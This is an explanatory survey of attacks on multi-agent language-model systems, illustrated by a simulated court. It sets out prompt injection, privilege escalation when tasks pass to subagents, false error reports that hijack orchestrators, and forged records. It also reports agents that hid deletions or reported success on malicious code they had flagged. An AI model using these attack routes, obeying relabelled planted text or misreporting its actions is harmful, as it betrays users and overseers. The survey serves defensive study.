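# Attacks on multi-agent AI systems whose agents have different roles and trust one another

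## Agents with different roles, and what it means for one to trust another

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language-model agents that share a task and pass text to one another. Each agent usually has its own job, its own rules and its own part of the information. One might search for documents, another might write a report from them, and another might decide whether the report goes to a customer. This division of labour works only because the agents rely on each other's output. The writing agent, for example, does not repeat the search. Attackers exploit this reliance by influencing what one agent writes, which can then influence the agents that read it, including agents the attacker could not reach directly.

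A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it a task, a context to read and actions it may take. The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output: its instructions, earlier messages, documents and the results of previous actions. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, builds the context and carries out the actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes the result as a loop. The model plans a step, the harness executes it and adds the outcome to the context, and the model plans again.

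A role is an agent's assigned function, with the rules, information and powers that go with it. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent as a model, a profile and a set of tools. The profile is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness places in the agent's context. These instructions describe the agent's role, such as planner or verifier, in plain language. Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in profile and tools.

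A role's harness constrains an agent much more strongly than its profile does. The profile is text, which a model can fail to follow, while the harness determines which actions the agent can take. A clerk whose profile forbids it to issue orders may still issue one, unless the harness gives it no action for doing so.

### Channels and trust

Developers connect agents in a few common patterns. An orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines what they return. In a fixed sequence, each agent passes its output to the next, as when one agent sorts insurance claims and another assesses them. In a debate, agents argue for opposing answers and a judging agent picks one.

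Such designs are less common in business than the research literature might suggest. Reid and colleagues consulted some Australian and other industry representatives in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely build agents to coordinate. Coding tools were the main exception, since they already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some customer-service systems also use a routing agent that passes a query to a specialist, usually with the whole original context.

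A channel is any means by which one agent's output enters another agent's context, such as a message, a function call, or a shared file. A system can be represented as a directed graph in which each agent is a point and each channel is an arrow from sender to receiver. The pattern of arrows is the system's topology. He et al. define topology equivalently, as a list of the agents that each agent may receive from and those it may send to.

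The arrows show which agents can reach which others, but not which agents rely on which. Agent B trusts agent A on a matter when B believes or obeys A's message about it without checking. Here, "believes" means only that B produces its output as if the claim were true. A check has to use something that A does not control, so a judge cannot check the clerk's summary by asking the clerk whether it is complete.

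Trust between agents need not be mutual, and it applies to particular subjects. A judge may trust a clerk on what the filings contain but not at all on how to rule. Trust can also extend to a third party. If the clerk copies a defendant's claim without checking it, the judge now relies on the defendant for that claim, although nobody designed the system that way.

Trust is still useful, since a judge that reread every filing would have no use for a clerk. But it matters whether the sender deserves that trust, and most systems never check. In 2025, He and colleagues found that most existing frameworks let agents act on incoming messages without any verification step. A year later, Reid and colleagues still listed among the risks that receiving agents tend to assume someone has approved an upstream request.

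### A simulated court

A simulated court with four agents will serve as the example throughout. The prosecutor reads a case file and searches the web. The defendant sees the charge and its own records. Both sides file documents with a clerk, which reads every filing and writes a summary. The judge reads the summary and both sides' arguments, but never the filings. It can issue orders that the harness carries out, such as striking out a document or releasing a record.

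| Agent | Sees | May do | Believes or obeys without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | The case file; web pages it finds | File documents; argue before the judge | That the case file is genuine; that a web page's author is who the page names; orders in the judge's name |
| Defendant | The charge; its own records | File documents; argue before the judge | That the charge states the whole accusation; orders in the judge's name |
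| Clerk | Every filing | Write the summary | That each filing comes from the party named on it |
| Judge | The clerk's summary; both sides' arguments | Issue orders | That the summary is accurate and complete |

The judge has a partial check on the clerk. If the defendant argues from a document that the summary omits, the judge can notice the mismatch, but it cannot open the filing to see whether the clerk or the defendant is right.

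Authority and information take different routes through a multi-agent system. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend drawing them as separate graphs. One graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. Its arrows are delegations, in which one agent passes a task to another, often with the authority to do it. The other graph records where content came from and where it can flow.

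The clerk hardly matters in the authority graph because it can't give orders, but it is the busiest point in the information graph because everything the parties file reaches the judge through it. Even though a stranger's web page has no authority, a sentence from it can travel from the prosecutor's search into a filing, then into the summary, and then into the judge's context. By then its provenance, the record of who first wrote it and how it got there, may be lost.

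Researchers have built courts much like this one for legal training and research, though not to test security. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *AgentCourt*, simulated 1,000 Chinese civil cases so that lawyer agents could improve by arguing against each other. One small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, played every role, including the clerk. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, built SimCourt, a criminal court with a judge, prosecutor, defence attorney, defendant and stenographer, as a cheaper substitute for mock trials. Each agent has a profile that states its duties, a memory that summarises earlier stages of the trial, and a strategy that it drafts before the hearing and revises after each stage.

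One result nevertheless bears on the clerk. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated five-stage civil trial with a judge, a plaintiff and a defendant. A separate model summarised the main stages, and later stages drew on those summaries. When only the summarising model was replaced with a much smaller one, the average score of the final judgments fell from 5.47 to 5.00. The exact gap is uncertain, because the comparison covers only 30 cases and the model that graded the judgments had also written the best-scoring summaries. The smaller model was not set up to attack the trial, so an ordinary loss of quality in the summaries was enough to make the judge's rulings worse.

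### Planted instructions and borrowed authority

The best-known way to abuse a channel is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. Security researchers call this form indirect because the candidate never accesses the recruiter's system.

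The weakness arises because a language model receives instructions and data as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The instruction to score the CV and the CV itself arrive in the same form, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them. A database engine, by contrast, can keep commands apart from stored data, so programmers can stop a customer's name from running as a command.

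Developers try to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking that determines whose instruction a model should follow when instructions conflict. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) states the rule: a model should follow a lower-priority instruction only when it does not conflict with a higher-priority one. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) formalizes this with five levels, numbered from L0, the highest: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data and tool outputs. If instructions at two levels conflict, the model must follow the higher-level one, and if they are compatible, it must follow both. On this view, a successful prompt injection is a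 failure to enforce the ranking, because text from the lowest level has overridden something above it.

The five levels have no obvious place for a message from another agent. It might reach the judge as a user message or as a tool output, depending on how the developer wrote the harness. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) object that models learn only a few fixed ranks, and that everything under one label gets the same rank. In the court, the clerk's summary and the defendant's argument could easily get the same rank.

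Zhang and colleagues therefore gave individual instructions explicit ranks, using up to twelve ranks, and tested models on 853 tasks. The best models of spring 2026 passed fewer than half, even though the conflicts between instructions were plain and undisguised. Passing a task required getting every winning instruction right, which is a harsh standard, and stronger models have appeared since.

Even a perfect instruction hierarchy would cover only half of the definition of trust, because it governs which instructions an agent obeys, not which claims it believes. A summary that falsely reports a confession contains no instructions, so the hierarchy has no conflict to resolve and the judge believes the summary.

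Researchers usually score attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker obtains the stated result. The rate depends heavily on how that result is defined. A benchmark cited by He and colleagues reports two versions of the rate, one of which accounts for whether the agent's output was valid. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, the agent produces unusable output in 40 of them, and it does what the attacker wanted in 30. The rate is 30% of all attempts, or 50% of the attempts with usable output. With several agents, researchers must also choose whether to score a particular agent or the whole system. If planted text makes the clerk write a false summary but the judge still rules correctly, the attack succeeded against the clerk but not against the court as a whole.

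Attackers most want to control the agent whose orders take effect, and the danger of someone misusing another's authority is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates other programs into runnable form, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost.

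Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from the company to write statistics and from the user to write debugging output, but it could not specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. This made it a confused deputy, a component with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a capability, a single token that both identifies one file and permits writing to it. The user could then pass on only permissions that the user had.

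Surapani and colleagues construct an example that carries the problem over to agents:

1. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The task only requires reading.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains text from an untrusted sender.
3. The text asks for something more than a summary, such as a payment or the forwarding of data.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent and drops the read-only limit on the way.
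5. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and executes the request.
6. The payment service confirms who is calling, but it cannot tell that a stranger's email, rather than the user, set the request in motion.

Every credential in the chain is genuine. As at Tymshare, the last component checks whether the caller has permission but not on whose behalf the caller is acting. Agents add a difficulty because a language model combines the user's request and the stranger's email into one context and then chooses an action by prediction, whereas Hardy's compiler kept track of which file was which. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that designers can limit the resulting harm but should not expect to remove the confusion.

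### Four attackers

Prompt injection is a technique that attackers in different positions can use. These positions need separate names because an attacker's position determines which text they can write and which of the court's beliefs that text can exploit.

An outsider has no role in the court and no credentials, and can attack only by publishing text that an agent may later read, such as a web page that turns up in the prosecutor's search. The outsider usually cannot see whether the agent read it or how the clerk then interpreted it.

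A party can cheat while acting within its role. The defendant is entitled to file documents and make arguments, but it could use those rights to file more documents than the clerk can handle, or to address a filing to the clerk's model instead of to the court. Confirming the sender's identity doesn't prevent this, because the messages do come from the defendant. Arguing more persuasively than the other side isn't cheating, though a judge that skill alone can sway is flawed.

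*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) is the closest to a security test among the simulated courts, and it concerns this attacker. Plaintiff and defendant agents chose from thirteen procedural moves, and a rule engine blocked the forbidden ones. The judge was a probability model with fixed tendencies and did not use a language model. In one scenario made up entirely of permitted moves, a bankruptcy filing freezes the case for sixty time steps, and a run of document requests after the freeze can drive up the other side's costs.

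The evidence that agents discover such tactics by themselves is weaker than it first appears. Badhe's reinforcement-learning agent earned reward for increasing its opponent's burden, so it was trained to look for these tactics. At least 95% of episodes crossed the threshold for exploitative play under every strategy tested, including a simple hand-written one, which suggests that the threshold was low. The work still supports the narrower claim that a rule engine can approve every move in a sequence that is harmful as a whole.

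A compromised agent is one inside the system whose instructions or outputs an attacker controls, perhaps because the attacker rewrote its profile or supplied the model it runs on. A compromised clerk can write whatever summary the attacker wants without having to trick anyone into misreading a document, and the judge believes the summary because the court relies on the judge trusting the clerk. An outsider who takes over an agent with planted text gains some of the same power, but must first get the agent to follow that text and may lose control when the agent's context changes.

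The last attacker alters messages in transit. The clerk writes an accurate summary and the judge reads carefully, but the attacker changes the text between them. He et al. note that this becomes possible when agents run on different servers, where an interceptor can both read and rewrite the traffic. Inspecting the clerk's model, profile and output would reveal nothing wrong. Only comparing what the clerk sent with what the judge received would expose the change.

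## How one agent's output becomes another agent's instruction

Text that an outsider plants on a web page has the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy, and recent models seldom follow instructions in it. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, tested three stock injection templates on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No template succeeded more than 5% of the time, and attacks tailored to the benchmark's scenarios succeeded at most 5.6% of the time. An attack is much more likely to succeed if the system itself raises the rank of the planted text, and many multi-agent systems do this whenever one agent delegates to another.

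Suppose the prosecutor in the simulated court can start a subagent, a helper that takes on part of its job. A sentence from a web page could then travel as follows:

1. The prosecutor opens the page, and the harness adds the page to the prosecutor's context with the label of a tool output.
2. One sentence on the page asks for some action, worded like a routine step in the prosecutor's task.
3. The prosecutor decides to hand that step over and writes a short task for the subagent.
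4. The harness starts the subagent with a fresh context and inserts the task as a message from the user.
5. The subagent reads what looks like a user's request and carries it out.

The label that marked the sentence as web content stayed in the prosecutor's context. Developers have good reasons to build delegation this way. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a harness for personal agents, explains that a subagent works in its own context so that a long subtask doesn't clutter the orchestrator's, and that the interface between the two is just a natural-language prompt. A plain prompt has no field that records who first wrote each sentence.

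### Three ranks for a piece of text

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, give this change of label a precise definition. They compress the instruction hierarchy into three ranks:

$$\text{tool} < \text{user} < \text{system-effective}$$

Tool rank covers whatever tools return, such as files, web pages and command output. User rank covers the user's messages and anything else the harness presents as a user message. System-effective rank covers standing instructions that can constrain an ordinary user task, including a developer's system prompt and a subagent's profile.

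For a piece of content $c$, the origin level $P(c)$ is the rank at which $c$ first enters the system. $P_{\text{har}}^{(\tau)}(c)$ is the rank that the harness gives $c$ when it builds a context at step $\tau$. The origin level never changes, but the harness assigns a rank afresh each time. Instruction privilege escalation has occurred if, after $k$ such steps,

$$P_{\text{har}}^{(k)}(c) > P(c).$$

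The sentence on the web page has $P(c) = \text{tool}$ but has user rank in the subagent's context, so it has escalated. This holds even if the subagent refuses to act on it, because escalation refers to the sentence's label rather than any harm it causes.

A project file's rank depends on the coding tool and on how the file is loaded. Some coding tools automatically load a file called AGENTS.md. OpenAI's Codex loads it at user rank, while Kimi and OpenCode load it at system-effective rank. An ordinary project file that an agent opens with a search or reading tool enters at tool rank.

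Older attacks disguise planted text as a user's message. After an escalation, the harness really has put the text in a user message, so a model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly will obey it unless a higher-ranking instruction forbids the action.

The notation works better for text that an agent copies than for text that it rewrites. If the prosecutor paraphrases the web page, it is debatable whether the subagent receives the same $c$. The experiments mostly avoid this problem because the main agent passed on a short command unchanged.

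### Delegation in six coding tools

In a preliminary trial, He, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5, running in Codex, read a repository containing an instruction to start a server with an obvious backdoor. The model inspected the code and refused. When the main agent instead passed the instruction to a subagent, the subagent started the server.

The full study covered six coding harnesses and 13 attack objectives, including stealing a service key, deleting an application's database and giving the attacker a permanent login. The attacker controlled only files that the agent read while setting up a harmless to-do application. The attack code was readable Python, so disguised code can't explain any model's failure to notice the danger.

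He, Chen and colleagues first tried three known attack methods, with up to ten attempts each, in which the malicious request had only the authority of tool output. Even with nothing reviewing the agents' actions, these methods worked in only 16 of the 234 combinations of method, harness and objective, 14 of them on Google's Gemini CLI. When text in the repository led the main agent to delegate the malicious step to another agent, the attacks achieved all 13 objectives on all six harnesses.

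| Harness and model | Tool-rank successes, of 39 | Success per attempt with delegation | Success once the text had escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31.7% | 100% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 61.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 | 61.7% | 100% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 | 64.9% | 96.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 72.5% | 96.2% |

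The study's headline figure for escalation to user rank, 97.3%, is based only on attempts in which the main agent passed the task on, as are the rates in the table's last column. It is the mean rate across nine set-ups, the six in the table and three of the same harnesses run again with automatic permission review, in which a second model approves or blocks each action. Over all attempts, the mean is about 65%. The two measures differ widely for Claude Code, whose main agent passed the command on in only about one attempt in three, but whose subagent then ran it every time.

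Permission review did not prevent the attacks, because the reviewing model took the relabelled text as evidence that the user had authorised the action.

To reach system-effective rank, the attacker's text had to become the profile of a custom subagent, which the harness then loaded as standing instructions. The mean success rate per attempt was 80.3%, which is comparable to the 65% figure but not to the 97.3% one. The 80.3% covers only attacks in which the profile told the subagent to call a separate script containing the harmful code. When the profile itself contained the code, the attack achieved 55 of 117 objectives, and Claude Code's subagent never complied.

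The 80.3% figure was also measured with a subagent already in place. Installing one succeeded in 46.2% to 100% of trials, depending on the harness, and required an agent to run the attacker's script, which is already a serious breach. System-effective rank adds persistence, because the harness reloads the planted profile in later sessions.

Escalation can happen with a single agent. Some harnesses let an agent store a goal or schedule a task, and later return the stored prompt to the same agent as a user message. He, Chen and colleagues tried four such routes in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and achieved every objective with all four.

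However, delegation changes the agent's context as well as the instruction's rank. A main agent often opened the script and saw what it did. The subagent received a brief task, without the repository text that might have made it suspicious, and often ran the script without looking. The study therefore shows that delegation bypasses a model's caution, but not how much of the effect comes from the message's label. A cleaner test would give the subagent the same task in the same fresh context, once as a user message and once as a tool output.

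### False status reports

Workers also send text back to the orchestrator that gave them the task. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) divides this text into data and metadata. Data is the content that agents produce, such as the text of a web page. Metadata is operational information, such as error messages, progress updates and reports that a task is complete. The orchestrator uses metadata to decide which agent to call next.

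Triedman and colleagues describe an attack that disguises data as metadata. A user asks the system to display a file, and a file-reading agent opens it. The file contains a fake error message, according to which the file can't be viewed until someone runs it as a program. The file-reading agent reports this as the outcome of its task. The orchestrator, which is meant to work around errors, then tells a code-running agent to run the file. Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking, because the planted text changes the order in which agents act. The file-reading agent has become a confused deputy, because its report makes the attacker's text credible to the orchestrator.

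Triedman and colleagues tested five orchestrators from three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with two OpenAI and two Google models. In the main test, a web page led the system to download and run a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. The success rate for this test is cited both as 58% to 90% and as 45% to 64%. The first range is for GPT-4o alone across the five orchestrators. The second gives each orchestrator's average over all the models tested with it. The individual results they published would give somewhat higher averages, about 49% to 77%.

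Ordinary prompt injections succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the same systems. An ordinary injection is an instruction to do something other than the user's task, so the model has to choose it over the user's instruction. A false error report avoids that conflict because the user wants to see the file and the report includes steps for opening it. The orchestrator therefore seems to serve the user by following them.

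*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes attribution confusion, in which an agent mistakes data for a user's command, from judgment manipulation, in which data misleads an agent's decision without passing for a command. False status reports rely largely on judgment manipulation, which an instruction hierarchy doesn't address.

The comparison somewhat favored the false reports, because Triedman and colleagues designed them for the systems under test but took the ordinary injections from three existing templates. A user's open request for the harmful action is a better comparison. GPT-4o never complied with such a request and explicitly refused 72% of the time, yet systems built on GPT-4o ran the same kind of program in most trials when a false report led them to it.

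The attack can also succeed without redirecting an orchestrator. In one of the AutoGen designs, agents take turns in a fixed order, with no orchestrator choosing the next one, and the attack still succeeded in 58% of trials on average. Agents in these systems see part of each other's history, so a code-running agent can read the false error on its turn and act on it directly.

Even an agent that spots the danger can send a misleading report. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which relied on that report and ordered the code to run. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) records a similar run with newer models from MiniMax. Two subagents read a page of programming advice, followed a planted instruction in it to delete a file, and returned the advice the user had asked for.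 The orchestrator accepted both reports, and its final answer didn't mention the deletion.

### Warnings that a summary drops

Delegation can also remove the clues that would let an orchestrator reject a false claim. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested this on Claude Code and Codex in November 2026. The test used a store of files about fictional events, with forged records planted beside the genuine one. Each forgery carried two clues: it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. An attack counted as successful if the system gave the forged answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly.

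In the most elaborate version, with five planted documents, Claude Code's orchestrator ran on Opus 5. When the orchestrator read the files itself, it pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 trials and accepted the false claim in one. When a subagent running on Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, read the files and reported back, the orchestrator accepted the claim in 75 of 180 trials. It did so in 21 of the 96 trials where the subagent's report kept the warning about provenance, and in 54 of the 84 where the report left it out.

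Those figures suggest that losing the warning caused many of the wrong answers, but nobody controlled which reports kept it. Wang and Mannby found no reliable link between a missing warning and a wrong answer for another kind of forgery, a note that claimed a senior archivist's authority. The subagent's strength mattered more consistently. When Opus 5 was also the subagent that did the reading, the system accepted neither forgery in any of its 180 trials. The successful forgeries looked like records and contained no requests. Planted text that gave an explicit instruction failed everywhere Wang and Mannby tried it.

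### One command from a user, a document and a peer

If rank alone decided what a model obeys, a peer agent would have no more influence than the user. In *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of a malicious command: the user's own message, hidden text in a document that the agent retrieved, and a peer agent that had read such a document. The command installed a program that gives an attacker remote control of the machine.

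The results differ greatly between versions of the paper. In the first version, 41.2% of the 17 models tested ran the command when it came from a user, 52.9% when it came from a document and 82.4% when it came from a peer. In the latest version, which tests 18 models, the figures are 94.4%, 83.3% and 100%. The list of models hardly changed, but the latest version tests them more intensively. It uses six variants of the malicious prompt for each source, runs each up to three times, and counts a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeds.

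Under that rule, almost every model fails for almost every source, so the 100% figure barely distinguishes peers from other sources. Only three models refused every variant from some other source but still obeyed a peer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused every variant from documents, and Llama 4 refused every variant from both documents and users. The number of successful variants is a more informative measure.

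| Model | From a user | From a document | From a peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 models, of 108 variants | 80 | 63 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Opus, of 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, of 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, of 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4, of 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, of 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3 14B, of 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Across all models, 81% of variants ran when they came from a peer agent, modestly more than the 74% that ran when they came from a user. Documents, which ranked second in the first version, now rank last. The effect of a peer is concentrated in the models that were already cautious. Claude 4 Opus ran two of the six variants for a user and five for a peer, while Qwen3 14B ran nearly all of them regardless of the source.

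Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply laxer rules to requests from other agents. That may be right, but the receiving agent also saw different text. When the command came from a user or a document, it came with odd spelling, demands for urgency or orders to ignore prior knowledge, which might make a model more likely to refuse. A peer agent could pass on the command alone. Removing the suspicious wording may have helped the attack even if the receiving agent trusted its peers no more than it trusted users. The receiving agent's profile also described it as an agent that others would call on for specific operations, so following a peer's request was part of its role.

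Other measurements don't support a general rule that models trust peers most. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six agents and found that injection through messages between them worked 31% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 100%, which is the share of models that failed at least once. Wang and Mannby gave models the same forged report, byte for byte, and changed only how it arrived. Models accepted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it came as a subagent's result, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came as a message from a peer. A tool result has almost no authority in the ranking of instructions, but models seem to trust it more than a peer's message as a source of facts.

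### Newer models and narrower permissions

Triedman and colleagues attacked systems that ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models, and most of the models in the peer comparison date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models resist many attacks of this type. In *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), an attack that led teams of web-browsing agents from one hostile site to another succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude 4.5, 50% with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude 4.6. Claude 4.6 usually warned about the suspicious instructions before it reached the second site. Stealthier versions of the attack might succeed more often, because this one used a recognisable pattern.

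*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted a standard set of prompt-injection tests to teams of agents and found a similar spread across models. In 949 trials per model with no added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The models' age doesn't fully explain the difference, since attacks on the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded only 2.1% of the time.

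The zero for GPT-5.5 in the adapted tests is hard to reconcile with the tests of coding tools, where the same model ran the attacker's script for every objective on the first attempt. The results probably differ because the two studies measure different things. The adapted tests place hostile text where a tool will return it and check whether any agent follows it. He, Chen and colleagues designed their text so that one agent would delegate it to another. Once that happens, resistance to hostile tool outputs doesn't help, because the text is no longer labelled as a tool output. A good score on ordinary injection tests is therefore weak evidence of safety against escalation.

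Recent models still often do what other agents ask. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested this without an attacker, using pairs of agents that could do each other favours. These favours bypassed the intended workflow and might break the work of absent teams. GPT-6-Luna carried out the favour 56% of the time, refused 7.5% of the time, and mostly took no action in the remaining cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried it out 46.5% of the time and refused 2% of the time. Some of this compliance makes agents useful to each other, but it also helps an attacker who can send messages through one of them.

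The receiving agent's permissions can also affect whether an attack works. In the attacks on coding tools, the false status reports and the peer comparison, the final agent can run programs. Lupinacci and colleagues tested how much their result depended on this by giving three models narrower tools in place of the open terminal. When the receiving agent could only test a network connection, none of the three models ran the peer's malicious command. They extracted the network address they needed and ignored the rest. The same restriction did not stop the attack when the command came from a user or a document.

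The protection disappeared when the researchers gave the agent a file-search tool instead. That tool can also run other programs, and all three models used this option for the attacker. A tool's risk therefore depends on everything it can do, not just what its name suggests. In the simulated court, an attack that starts on a web page and goes through the prosecutor's subagent can do only what the harness allows the subagent to do. If the subagent can only search and file documents, the attacker can cause a misleading filing but can't steal a password. The forged records that misled Claude Code needed no extra permissions, because the harm was a wrong answer.

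### Whether the fault lies in the model or in the harness

The clearest evidence that the harness is at fault comes from a test in which the models had almost no opportunity to make mistakes. Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL, a design that protects a single agent by splitting its work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's instruction and writes a program that fixes which actions the agent may take. A quarantined model handles untrusted data but can't add any actions. Text planted in that data can influence what the agent writes but can't give it a new task.

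They connected three agents, each protected in this way and running on GPT-5.2, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their original plans, but the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

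They also prove that the problem is general. They define control-flow integrity as the property that only the user's instruction and other trusted information determine the program of actions a system may take. Untrusted data may select among branches already in that program but can't add new ones. The proof covers any system of at least two agents, arranged as parents and children, with one tool that returns untrusted data. It assumes that agents are flexible enough that some user request can make an agent call a tool and then call another agent with an instruction that depends on the tool's result.

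- If the agent with that tool has a child, some request makes it put the tool's result into the child's instructions.
- If it has a parent, some request makes it return the result to the parent, which then calls it again with instructions that contain the result.

In both cases untrusted data shapes an agent's plan, so the system lacks control-flow integrity even if every agent in it has that property.

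The proof shows that at least one request opens the gap, but not that typical requests do. In the adapted injection tests, attacks on teams of individually protected agents succeeded 0.5% of the time with GPT-4.1, 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and never with the other three models. All the successful attacks were cases of boundary laundering.

The harness's label is in a sense correct, because the orchestrator acts as the subagent's user and the task did come from it. But the label also extends the orchestrator's authority to everything in its message, including sentences that it only passed on. The subagent can't correct for this because it isn't told where each sentence came from. Only the harness could record that information, and provenance labels that do so are among the proposed defences.

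How often an attack reaches the relabelling still depends on the model. Claude Code's main agent failed to pass on the attacker's command in about two out of three attempts. In the web-browsing teams, the attack success rate ranged from zero to 83% depending on the model. Replacing a strong subagent with a cheap one made Claude Code and Codex accept forged records that they had otherwise almost always rejected.

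For attacks that give orders, then, the harness creates the weakness and the model affects how easily an attacker can reach it. The model is more responsible when an attack relies on false claims. In Wang and Mannby's trials, 21 of the 96 reports that kept the warning about provenance still led Opus 5 to the forged answer, although the harness had delivered the warning intact.

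## How contradictory rules between agents are exploited

Most of the attacks described so far depend on an agent misjudging a piece of text. An attacker can also exploit agents that follow their rules correctly, if those rules don't fit together. A developer can write a sensible profile for each agent, test each agent separately, and still build a system whose rules contradict each other in one of three ways:

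- An agent's role rules forbid what a peer requests. The judge may not discuss a sealed record, for example, and the prosecutor asks for a summary of it.
- Two agents have different rules for the same act. The clerk must reject any filing that names a protected witness, but the prosecutor may name that witness in argument.
- Several rules each make sense but jointly produce a wrong result, such as a verdict that rests on a fact nobody had a chance to dispute.

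An agent has the best chance of noticing a conflict when a peer asks it to do something its own rules forbid, because its context contains both the rule and the request. When two agents have different rules for the same action, each agent's context may contain only its own rule. When rules that are sensible individually together produce a bad result, the conflict may not appear in any agent's context.

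### When a peer asks for something an agent's rules forbid

The instruction hierarchy should settle a clash between a role rule and a request. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, write this as a set. If $\mathcal{I}(C)$ contains all the instructions in a context $C$, the model should follow only the active ones:

$$\mathcal{A}(C) = \{\, i \in \mathcal{I}(C) : \text{no } j \in \mathcal{I}(C) \text{ both conflicts with } i \text{ and outranks it} \,\}$$

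If two agents of equal rank send the judge incompatible requests, the hierarchy doesn't determine which one the judge should follow. The outcome then depends on the wording or order of the messages, which an attacker can influence.

The same message can be data in one context and an instruction in another. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email in which someone asks when a company will release its next model. The email is data to report if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but a request to act on if the user has asked for replies to new emails. Similarly, a developer who tells the judge to "respond to the parties' requests" turns everything the parties write from data into requests to act on.

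The published rules of the large developers mostly tie an instruction's authority to its position in the conversation. The core of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, is a chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. Under an earlier edition's wording, which OpenAI has used to test its models, the assistant must follow all system, developer and user instructions except those that conflict with a higher authority. The first edition (2024), as quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, also required models to treat instructions inside tool outputs and quoted text as information with no authority of its own.

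Neither clause gives other agents their own rank, so an agent's message has only the authority of the label the harness gives it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 edition with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. The Spec also describes an aim, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

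Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows an AI agent to be one of Claude's principals (the parties whose instructions Claude should act on) if the agent occupies the position of an operator or user. Claude should treat instructions from any other agent as information. This is clearer than relying on a label, but the harness still determines who occupies which position. If an orchestrator passes on planted text, that text comes from a legitimate principal, so the rule alone would not stop it.

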